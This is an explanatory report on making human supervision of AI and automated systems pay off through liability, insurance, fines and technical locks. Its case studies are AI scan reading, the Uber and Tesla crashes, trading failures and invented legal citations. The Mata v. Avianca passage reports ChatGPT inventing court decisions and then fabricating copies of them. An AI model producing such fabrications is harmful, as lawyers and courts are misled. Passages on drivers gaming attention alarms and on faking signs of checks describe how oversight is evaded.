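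Bauer looks for a solution in contracts. A company that sells AI readings of scans, with human doctors as a backup, could promise to pay customers a fixed sum if a reading is wrong. A company with capable doctors would expect to pay less often, so the promise is a sign of quality that a less capable competitor could not afford to copy.

For the customer to recover the full loss on average, the sum has to exceed the loss, because some failures go undetected. If a failure costs €100,000 and the customer can prove 80% of failures, the sum must be at least €100,000 / 0.8 = €125,000. It has to be higher if the customer checks the readings with an AI tool built on the same model as the system, since the tool may miss some of the same errors. If the tool misses a quarter of the failures that the customer could otherwise prove, only 60% remain provable and the sum rises to about €167,000.

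Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. English courts reject a payment that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as such an interest. Such a contract also wouldn't help a patient who isn't a party to it, so he needs a more direct way to prove capability.

### What 100 planted errors could prove

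Suppose the hospital planted 100 wrong "clear" results among its doctors' normal work in the months before the patient's scan. Each of the 100 scans contained a tumour that independent specialists could see. The doctors had about 30 seconds per scan and caught 20 of the errors. Allowing for chance, their true catch rate was probably between 13% and 29%.

A court could infer that the doctors' review was a poor safeguard, even though the hospital had assigned and trained them all. If managers knew the test result and changed nothing, the patient would have strong evidence that the hospital was negligent. The test would not prove that this doctor was careless. If her colleagues did equally badly, the more likely cause is the working conditions, which the hospital controls.

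The patient would also have to prove that better supervision would have helped him. Suppose the hospital repeated the test with three minutes per scan and similar errors, and the doctors caught 70 out of 100. If they would still have caught the 20 they found in a hurry, the extra time accounts for 50 of the 80 errors they had missed. The chance that more time would have saved a given missed case is therefore

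(70 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 62.5%.

Many courts, including those in England and the United States, generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so the patient could succeed on this point. If the doctors had caught only 50 errors with more time, the figure would be 30/80, or 37.5%, and he would probably fail, even though the hospital's supervision would have been just as poor. Even the higher figure is uncertain, because with 100 errors in each test, the true value could plausibly be from about 49% to 73%.

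A good result would help the hospital. If its doctors had caught 90 of the 100 errors at their normal pace, their true detection rate would probably be between 82% and 95%. The hospital could then argue that it supervised the system well and that the patient's case was one of the few that even good doctors miss. The patient would need more specific evidence, such as a log showing that the doctor closed his scan after one second.

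These inferences hold only if the test resembles the real case. A test with large, obvious tumours on images from the old scanner would be little guide to a case involving a small tumour on an image from the new one. A test after the accident would also be less reliable, because doctors who know a court is interested will read more carefully than usual.

Hospitals may prefer not to run such tests, since a bad result could help a patient sue them. Ramakrishnan describes the same problem among AI developers, who may avoid investigating or disclosing risks for fear of liability. One remedy would be to add regular testing to the specified duties and to presume negligence if a hospital has no results. Any protection for hospitals that do test should depend on whether the planted errors were realistic and how the hospital responded to a bad result. If protection depended on the score alone, hospitals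 would have a reason to plant errors that nobody could miss.

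## What sanctions make compliance the cheaper choice?

Even if a patient can prove that nobody checked his scan, a hospital may find it cheaper to skip the checks and pay the occasional claim. It has a financial reason to supervise its tumour system only if the expected sanction exceeds the cost of supervising. The expected sanction is the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it.

Suppose a check costs €4 per scan and prevents a €50,000 harm that would otherwise occur once in 5,000 scans. The check prevents an average of €10 of harm per scan, so the hospital should make it. But some patients never learn that a doctor missed their tumour, and others don't sue, or sue and lose. If only one harm in five leads to payment, the hospital's expected liability without checks is €2 per scan, which is €2 less than the check costs.

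The hospital would have to pay once in 25,000 unchecked scans, so the payment must exceed 25,000 × €4 = €100,000, twice the harm, to change its choice. A €50,000 payment could also be enough if the chance of having to pay rose above 40%, for example because better logs made lapses easier to prove. Many doctors would check anyway because they care about their patients, but a manager who sets the budget for checks may never meet a patient.

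### Dividing the harm by the chance of payment

A common rule in the economics of law is to set the payment at the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. Here that gives €50,000 / 0.2 = €250,000, which raises the expected liability to €10 per scan, the same as the expected harm. A payment just above €100,000 would be enough for this check, but a court would have to know that the check costs €4. If it really cost €7, the hospital would skip it at that payment, although it would still be worth making. At €250,000 the hospital makes any check that costs less than €10, and the court doesn't need to know the cost.

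Bauer cites the legal scholar Craswell's warning that the rule is valid only if the chance of a sanction doesn't vary with the circumstances. Suppose a hospital has to pay for half of the obvious tumours it misses but only a tenth of the subtle ones. With awards of €250,000, it expects to pay €125,000 for each obvious miss and €25,000 for each subtle one. It will put too much effort into avoiding the errors that are easy to prove and too little into avoiding the rest.

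Courts also rarely know how many harms go uncompensated, and a larger award gives the hospital more reason to hide evidence. In most of Europe, courts award only compensation, so they couldn't apply the rule even if they knew the right multiple.

### Parties that cannot pay

Suppose a small clinic has only €60,000 to lose. Whatever the court awards, the clinic's expected loss is at most €60,000 / 25,000 = €2.40 per scan, so it will not pay €4 for a check. The clinic is judgment-proof, and raising the award from €250,000 to €1 million would not change its choice.

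*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* gives a general formula from the economist Steven Shavell. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. But a strictly liable company whose assets, y, are smaller than h will minimise x + p(x)y instead, so its spending on care depends on its own wealth. For example, if the probability of harm falls in inverse proportion to spending, a company whose assets cover a quarter of the harm will spend half as much on care as it should.

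Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof, and Bauer cites work by Che and Spier on how they can arrange their finances to shield their assets. For example, a manufacturer might put its riskiest system into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

Compulsory insurance provides money for victims, but it encourages care only if the premium depends on how careful the clinic is. Suppose the clinic reads 10,000 scans a year and faces awards of €250,000. Without checks, expected claims are €100,000 a year. Checking every scan costs €40,000 a year and prevents them. An insurer that could see whether the clinic checks would charge it about €100,000 more for not checking, so the clinic would check. If the insurer can't tell and charges every clinic the same, the clinic saves €40,000 by not checking and no longer risks even its own €60,000.

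Insurance also doesn't solve the problem of harms that never lead to payment. If courts award only the €50,000 of actual harm, the clinic's expected claims fall to €20,000 a year. Even a perfectly informed insurer would then discount the premium by only about €20,000 for checks that cost €40,000.

In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) treat deterrence and spreading risk as separate aims of liability. They note that the Expert Group wanted losses to fall on either the cheapest cost avoider or the party that can insure most cheaply. These may be different parties. A clinic, for example, may be best placed to prevent an error, while a manufacturer with thousands of customers may get better insurance terms.

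As a compromise, the insurer can pay the victim and then recover the money from a policyholder who neglected a specified duty. British law allows this when a car's owner ignores a critical update. The victim is paid even if the insurer recovers nothing, but the threat of recovery does little to deter an owner with no money.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies used to cover losses from AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that lawyers call this "silent AI" and that it is ending. Insurers have little history of losses to calculate premiums from, and AI can turn one mistake into thousands of claims. For example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line might pass a whole defective batch before anyone notices.

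The Insurance Services Office, the Verisk unit that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By mid-year, a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states.

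That figure doesn't show how many customers have lost cover, since an insurer can file an exclusion before using it. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thought wider use would probably follow the filings. Most insurers still had no wording on AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

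Insurers and policyholders could dispute what the standard exclusions cover. The exclusions define generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses". Few people would call the tumour system generative AI, but an insurer might argue that "clear" is a response. (A hospital's malpractice cover is usually a separate policy, which these exclusions don't change.) The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, October 2026).

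Verisk's office also drafted an exclusion for multiple, exemplary or punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Under a policy with this exclusion, a company could not rely on its insurer to pay the extra €200,000 in the example. A rich company would then have more reason to be careful, but a poor one still couldn't pay.

Some insurers sell new policies specifically for AI. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reports that these policies are becoming more common, although much of the risk still falls under several older types of policy. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) mentions policies from 2025 and 2026 that cover at least about $10 million per organisation. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no insurer operating under full state regulation offered a replacement for the lost general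 liability cover.

Insurance that depends on supervision is at an earlier stage. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million for a plan to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026). *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the broker Lockton expects that insurers may price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective. New limits on automated employment decisions in California have made human oversight more important to insurers that cover employers, according to *California’s new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* (Snape, 2026).

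An insurance exclusion that applies to any use of AI is a poor incentive to supervise, because a company that checks every output loses the same cover as one that checks none. A rich company has more reason to take care because it bears its own losses, but a poor one is left unable to pay a judgment against it. A premium discount for measured supervision would be more useful, as would requiring the insured company to test its supervisors regularly.

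### Other sanctions

Damages are only one way of making neglect expensive. The table compares five other sanctions by what each party stands to lose.

| Sanction | User | Operator | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Little, if the duty binds only the employer | Money, even if nobody was hurt | Money, for poor design or monitoring |
| Loss of a liability cap or defence | Protection from claims, or part of their own claim | Protection from large damages | Protection from large damages |
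| Suspension of approval | The licence to drive or practise | The right to run the system or service | Sales to every customer |
| Personal liability of managers | Nothing, unless the user is also a manager | The money or career of whoever sets staffing | The money or career of whoever approves a release |
| Technical lock | Use of the system until supervision resumes | Output, when staff fail to supervise | Customers who dislike the lock |

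A fine can make compliance cheaper when damages alone are too low to do so. Suppose the hospital reads 50,000 scans a year. Without checks, it saves €200,000 and expects to pay €100,000 in damages, so it gains €100,000. If inspectors catch it in one year out of ten, a fine of more than €1 million makes skipping the checks unprofitable. The AI Act's ceilings allow fines that large, although an authority may impose much less than the maximum. A fine doesn't depend on a patient noticing or proving anything, but it does require inspectors, and it works no better than damages against a clinic with no money.

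Another approach is to offer protection from liability as a reward. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses immunity in exchange for measures such as independent audits and disclosure. But immunity is worth no more than the liability it removes. In the example, the hospital expects to pay only €2 per scan, so immunity would not persuade it to spend €4 on a check. The reward works best where courts already impose heavy liability, but it leaves the injured patient with nobody to sue.

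Suspension can work against a company with few assets, because one with €60,000 in the bank may still have a product that earns €500,000 a year. But if hundreds of hospitals rely on the system, suspending it may harm patients, and a manufacturer that knows this may not take the threat seriously. A more believable threat is to suspend only new sales, or one use of the system, until the manufacturer repairs the fault.

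Personal liability affects people who might otherwise treat a company's fines as a cost of business. It should fall on whoever decides how many scans each doctor reads. If the law instead lets the company name any employee as the responsible supervisor, that employee becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little control over. Insurance that pays on a manager's behalf weakens the effect of liability, as insurance does for companies.

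A technical lock works without a court or an inspector. The tumour system could withhold its output until the doctor records her own reading, and a car could slow down and stop safely if the driver ignores repeated warnings to watch the road. The sanction is small but almost certain. If the system is worth €6 per scan to the hospital, the hospital will accept a €4 check to keep using it, but if it is worth only €3, the hospital will stop using it.

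Locks give users a reason to supervise, but they respond to signs of supervision, such as open eyes or a completed form, and people can fake some of these. A lock can also be dangerous where stopping is riskier than continuing, so it needs a safe fallback. A manufacturer that installs a lock may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so the law usually has to give manufacturers a reason to build one.

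### Side effects and remedies

Producing evidence of a check is often cheaper than doing the check. If inspectors look only at signatures, a click that costs almost nothing protects the hospital as well as a €4 reading does. Sanctions should therefore depend on results where possible, such as the share of planted errors that doctors catch. An insurer can also audit more than the signatures, and Bauer suggests looking at training logs, staffing rosters and drills for unusual cases.

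Sanctions that are too large cause excessive caution. Suppose a legislature sets awards at €250,000 because only one harm in five leads to payment. If better logs then raise that chance to one in two, the expected liability becomes €25 per scan, and the hospital will pay up to €25 for a check that saves €10. Awards should therefore fall as proof gets easier. The law could also give a defence to doctors who made a specified check, and liability for needless biopsies would stop them from overriding every "clear" to protect themselves.

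An operator may also give up a system that does more good than harm. Suppose the tumour system earns the hospital €3 per scan after the cost of checks and gives patients another €20 of benefit through earlier treatment, but still causes €5 of harm that no check could prevent. The system is worth €18 per scan overall, but if the hospital has to pay for all the harm, it loses €2 per scan and stops using it.

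One remedy is to hold hospitals without the system to the same standard of accuracy, since doctors working alone also miss tumours. Another is a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault, which Haykel calls the "net". It could pay for unavoidable errors while the hospital remained liable for its lapses. If hospitals fund the scheme, their contributions should depend on how well they supervise, so that careful hospitals don't subsidise careless ones.

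The hardest side effect to correct is that operators may avoid monitoring for the same reason that they may avoid planted tests. Suppose that a hospital's chance of having to pay damages rises from one in five to one in two if it monitors the system. It must then either pay €5 per scan in expected damages or spend €4 on checks. If it keeps no records, it expects to pay only €2, so not monitoring is the cheapest choice.

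A presumption of fault for missing records, like the one suggested for missing test results, would change this. If nearly every harm then led to payment, ignorance would cost close to €10 per scan. The presumption can't help patients who never find out about the error, so inspectors should also check that the records exist. In return, courts could offer some protection, for example by refusing to admit voluntary reports of near misses as evidence, but they should still admit the log of the injured patient's own scan.

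### A promise to pay as proof of skill

A company can also create a sanction for itself. Bauer proposes that sellers of AI readings show that their doctors are capable by promising to pay for failures.

There is some evidence that doctors can lose the necessary skill. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma (a type of growth) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other researchers dispute that the AI caused the fall.

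Two companies offer AI readings of scans with doctors as a backup. The AI fails on one scan in 1,000. One company's doctors catch 90% of the failures and the other's catch 30%. As in the earlier example, each failure the doctors miss costs the customer €100,000, and customers can prove 80% of these missed failures.

Skilled doctors prevent an extra €60 of harm per scan. If customers believe that only the skilled company would make the promise, they will pay €60 more per scan, plus what they expect to receive under the promise.

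| Promised payment per failure | Extra price per scan | Skilled company pays out per scan | Unskilled company would pay out per scan | Unskilled company's gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | €68 | €8 | €56 | €12 |
| €150,000 | €72 | €12 | €84 | −€12 |

Copying the skilled company's promise is profitable only if the promised sum is below €125,000, which is also the sum that would fully compensate customers on average. A promise of €150,000 is therefore a credible sign of skill, but customers learn nothing from one of €100,000. In either row, the skilled company earns €60 more per scan, which it can spend on keeping its doctors in practice.

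The limits that courts set on such payments vary by country. The table shows how Bauer describes them.

| Country | Rule on agreed payments | Multiple of the loss in Bauer's model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Limited by the expected or actual loss | 1 |
| Austria | Judges can reduce excessive payments | About 1.2 to 2 |
| England and Wales | Not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | 4 |
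| India | The English test, since December 2025 | 4 |
| Germany, negotiated contracts between businesses | Judges lack their usual power to reduce payments | 3 to 25 |

The reading company needs a multiple of more than 1.25, so its promise would fail in the United States. The English figure comes from a loan case in which the courts accepted a default interest rate of four times the normal one, and it is not a fixed limit. German courts are much stricter about standard terms than about negotiated ones.

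The company must also have the money to pay, so the judgment-proof problem applies here too. Insurance does not necessarily help. If an insurer covers the whole €150,000 promise without auditing the doctors, it might charge both companies the average of their expected payouts, €48 per scan. The unskilled company could then copy the promise and gain €24. Bauer concludes that insurance makes the promise a more valuable signal only to the extent that the insurer checks the skill behind it. Without checks, insurance also gives the skilled company less reason to keep its skill, because both companies pay the same premium.

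*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) estimates how the insurance exclusions of January 2026 could affect such promises. Its model covers 24 combinations of work type and country. At one assumed level of reliance on shared AI models, promises could work in 12 of them before the exclusions and only four afterwards. Bauer also argues that the damage could outlast the exclusions. Courts might see no interest worth protecting in a market where nobody can afford a credible promise, and their stricter rulings could remain after cover returned.

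These results come from theoretical models, and Bauer chose many of the numbers instead of estimating them from data on real promises. He also heads a compliance firm and publishes a book for practitioners based on this research, so he has a commercial interest in companies wanting to prove their oversight. The basic reasoning is still sound, but the prediction about lasting damage is much more speculative because it assumes that courts decide whether an interest deserves protection by looking at whether the market already rewards it.

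Where courts won't enforce a large enough promise, Bauer proposes making failures easier to prove, through better logs and agreed tests of what counts as a failure. If customers could prove 95% of failures instead of 80%, the promised payment would have to exceed only about €105,000. American courts might still refuse to enforce the extra €5,000, but better logs would also help the patient, whom the promise does not cover.

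## What happened where such duties were enforced?

Courts and regulators have for years enforced duties to supervise automated systems in driving, share trading and legal work. A driver must watch the road while software steers, a broker must keep its trading programs within limits, and a lawyer must check the cases a chatbot suggests. For each field, we can ask who owed the duty, how breaches came to light, what consequences followed, and whether people behaved differently afterwards.

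### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to brake if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then variously as a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response so that the car would not brake for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's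 own emergency braking while the test software was driving. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it.

The Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Some months before the crash, the company had removed the second employee from each test car. It filmed its safety drivers, but its managers rarely looked at the recordings. Uber could therefore have found out long before anyone died that drivers were not watching the road.

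In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Before she was charged, Uber had already put a second employee back in its test cars, started monitoring drivers in real time and left Volvo's braking switched on, so the prosecution cannot have caused these changes. The crash, the publicity and Arizona's suspension of Uber's testing are more plausible causes. No sentence for Vasquez could have produced the changes either, because she had no authority to make them.

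### Benavides v. Tesla

The driver was also the obvious person to blame for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck two people, according to a pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

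Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a jury found the company 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The figure of $329 million in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* also includes the 67% of the compensation that the jury attributed to McGee, which Tesla doesn't have to pay.

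The claimants said that the car lacked three features: geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that kind of road; a camera to check that he was paying attention; and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The first two directly concern supervision. On this view, a manufacturer that sells a system needing an attentive driver has to do something about drivers who predictably stop paying attention.

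The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) disputes this reasoning in support of Tesla. It argues that these features were not customary in 2019, that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the product was made, and that nobody needs a warning about looking for a phone while driving at speed. It adds that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale at the time would have prevented the crash. The last point is the strongest because it concerns causation. The point about custom is weaker because General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on roads the company had mapped. Few cars had such features, but Tesla almost certainly knew they were feasible.

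The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of fault. They are 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but only about 1.6 times the total. Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, so a court that applied the limit to Tesla's share alone would cut them to about $128 million. Electrek objects that such a cap would weaken the verdict's effect on a company that has oversold its driver assistance. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there was nothing to punish because the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

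In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Tesla has settled another case, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A settlement compensates the family but spares the company a public trial, and people learned from the trial in *Benavides*. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert working for the claimants had recovered crash data that Tesla had said it did not have.

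### Do alarms and recalls make drivers watch the road?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts could lose access to Autopilot's steering function. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, had been investigating for more than two years. In 59 of the crashes it analysed, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react to the hazard.

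The recall changed the cars, but its effect on drivers is harder to judge. In April 2024, only months after the update, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that had already received it. Those crashes don't prove that the recall failed, because two million cars will have some crashes under any system. The useful comparison would be crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads.

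In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, 14 people each drove a Tesla for a month. Together they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Most of the time they responded within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and with practice they let fewer warnings escalate. They also learned how long they could do something else before the next warning came.

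The alarms got drivers to do what silenced them. Drivers can satisfy a steering-wheel sensor more easily than a camera, but the Institute found few good safeguards of any kind on the market. When it rated 14 partial automation systems in March 2024, 11 scored "poor" and only one reached "acceptable".

California's motor vehicle department tried a different sanction, threatening to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state on the grounds that the name "Autopilot" overstated what the system could do. It dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing. The threat seems to have changed the wording quickly. If the old name made drivers overconfident, the change may help new buyers, but people who have used the system for years will probably rely on their own experience of it.

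### What the trading rules require

Trading firms use programs that send thousands of orders a second, far too many for a person to approve. The duty to control these programs therefore falls on the firm, which meets it largely by setting limits in advance.

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so through them. Each broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, so it can't simply rely on a customer's promise to be careful. It must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

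The European Union's rules, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about stopping trading systems. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also know which program and which trader or client each order came from, since otherwise it might have to shut down everything to stop one fault. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. For the hospital's tumour system, the AI Act requires a way to halt the system safely but sets no time limit for noticing that it has gone wrong.

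### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest share traders in America when it lost control of its own software on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order of October 2013 tells the story in detail:

1. Knight's order router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told the function when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
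2. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that it could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.
4. On the morning of 1 August, before trading opened, an internal system sent 97 emails to Knight staff mentioning an error with Power Peg. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
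5. When trading opened, the eighth server treated the new signal as the old one. It kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.
6. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. If the loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $10 million a minute, so stopping all orders after five minutes would have saved around $400 million. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

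The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Investors had to rescue the firm within days, and a competitor took it over the following year. The fine was less than 3% of the $460 million loss, so firms that learned from Knight's example presumably worried more about the loss than about the regulator. A trading firm bears much of the damage from its own errors, whereas a hospital that misses a tumour bears little unless the patient sues and wins. Yet even the risk of such a large loss had not led Knight to have a second technician check eight servers, and an expected sanction can't motivate managers who haven't noticed the risk.

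### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In a later case, at Citigroup in London in May 2022, preset limits stopped only part of a mistaken order. A trader who wanted to sell shares worth $58 million filled in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in portions. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. Share prices across Europe fell briefly.

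The trader had seen a warning before sending the order, but only the first 18 of its 711 lines were visible without scrolling, and the software let the trader dismiss it without reading the rest. Britain's financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. They criticised the firm for having no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order, and for the slow reactions of the staff monitoring trades.

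The comparison with Knight is mildly encouraging, because automatic limits stopped more than half of an absurd order before it reached the market and a person could cancel the rest. But a warning that a trader could dismiss gave almost no protection, as the experiments on automation bias would suggest.

Regulators still find gaps in firms' controls during ordinary inspections. The Financial Conduct Authority's review of algorithmic trading controls, published in August 2025, found improvements, but some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the traders, and some annual self-assessments had too little detail. In the United States, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA has repeatedly reported that some firms could not explain why they had set their limits at particular levels. A firm could satisfy a checklist by setting a $10 billion limit on a desk that trades $50 million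 a day, but that limit would stop very little.

### The duty to check a citation

American lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The duty falls on the person who signs, even if an assistant or a tool wrote the text. The same rule applies to litigants who represent themselves, although courts often treat them more leniently.

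Some courts are making the duty more explicit. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in Texas and California. Careful lawyers were already doing most of what these rules require, but the rules leave less room to argue about what counts as a reasonable inquiry.

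The best-known breach occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injured passenger's claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000.

Sanctions since then have varied widely. In one bankruptcy appeal, the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted a sanction (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*). A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, lists a six-month suspension from practice before one federal appeals court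 and an Oregon case where penalties and legal fees came to $110,204. By its count, American courts had dealt with 587 cases involving lawyers by October 2026. Of these, only 158 have a monetary amount on record, with a median of $3,000, and 116 led to professional sanctions.

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the sanction, and that delay, concealment and blaming others after the error is discovered often make it worse. This gives lawyers a good reason to correct the record but a weaker reason to check for errors in the first place, because a lawyer who intends to apologise promptly if caught can expect a light sanction.

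Firms can also receive lighter penalties if they have the right procedures. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and submitted a filing containing quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. His firm, which already had a policy on AI and had given training to over 200 members of staff, escaped a penalty, while he had to pay $2,500 himself. The policy and training were evidence of effort, but they had evidently not led even the subcommittee's chair to routinely read the decisions he cited.

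### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has been collecting such decisions since April 2025 in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Some cases ended in a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

The totals below come from the database and four accounts of it: Willison (2025), Social Science Space, Vaquill, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

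| Date | Cases listed | Entries added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 | 3.0 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

A running total can only go up, so the number of new decisions is more informative about deterrence. That number has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

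The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. On 19 October, according to Demir, the database held 1,264 matters from 2026. Five weeks later, it held 1,273 from the first three quarters alone, so Charlotin must have added at least nine decisions from before October in between. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so a decline in decisions this autumn partly reflects filings from the spring or summer.

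### Failed deterrence, more use or better detection?

The number of cases that courts report depends on four things:

reported cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share that nobody checks before filing × share that a court detects and reports.

Reported cases can increase even when sanctions make lawyers more careful. Suppose that in one year lawyers produce 10,000 filings with AI, and 5% contain an invented citation. If lawyers fail to check 40% of those, and courts report half of these unchecked filings, there are 100 reported cases. The next year lawyers produce 50,000 such filings, and fear of sanctions halves the unchecked share to 20%. If the other rates stay the same, courts report 250 cases.

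Greater use of AI is therefore enough to explain a large increase, and it very likely explains much of the rise in 2025. But nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted filings, so we can't tell how much. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opponents now know what to look for and Charlotin sells an automated checker. UNC Law Library points out that we see only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it.

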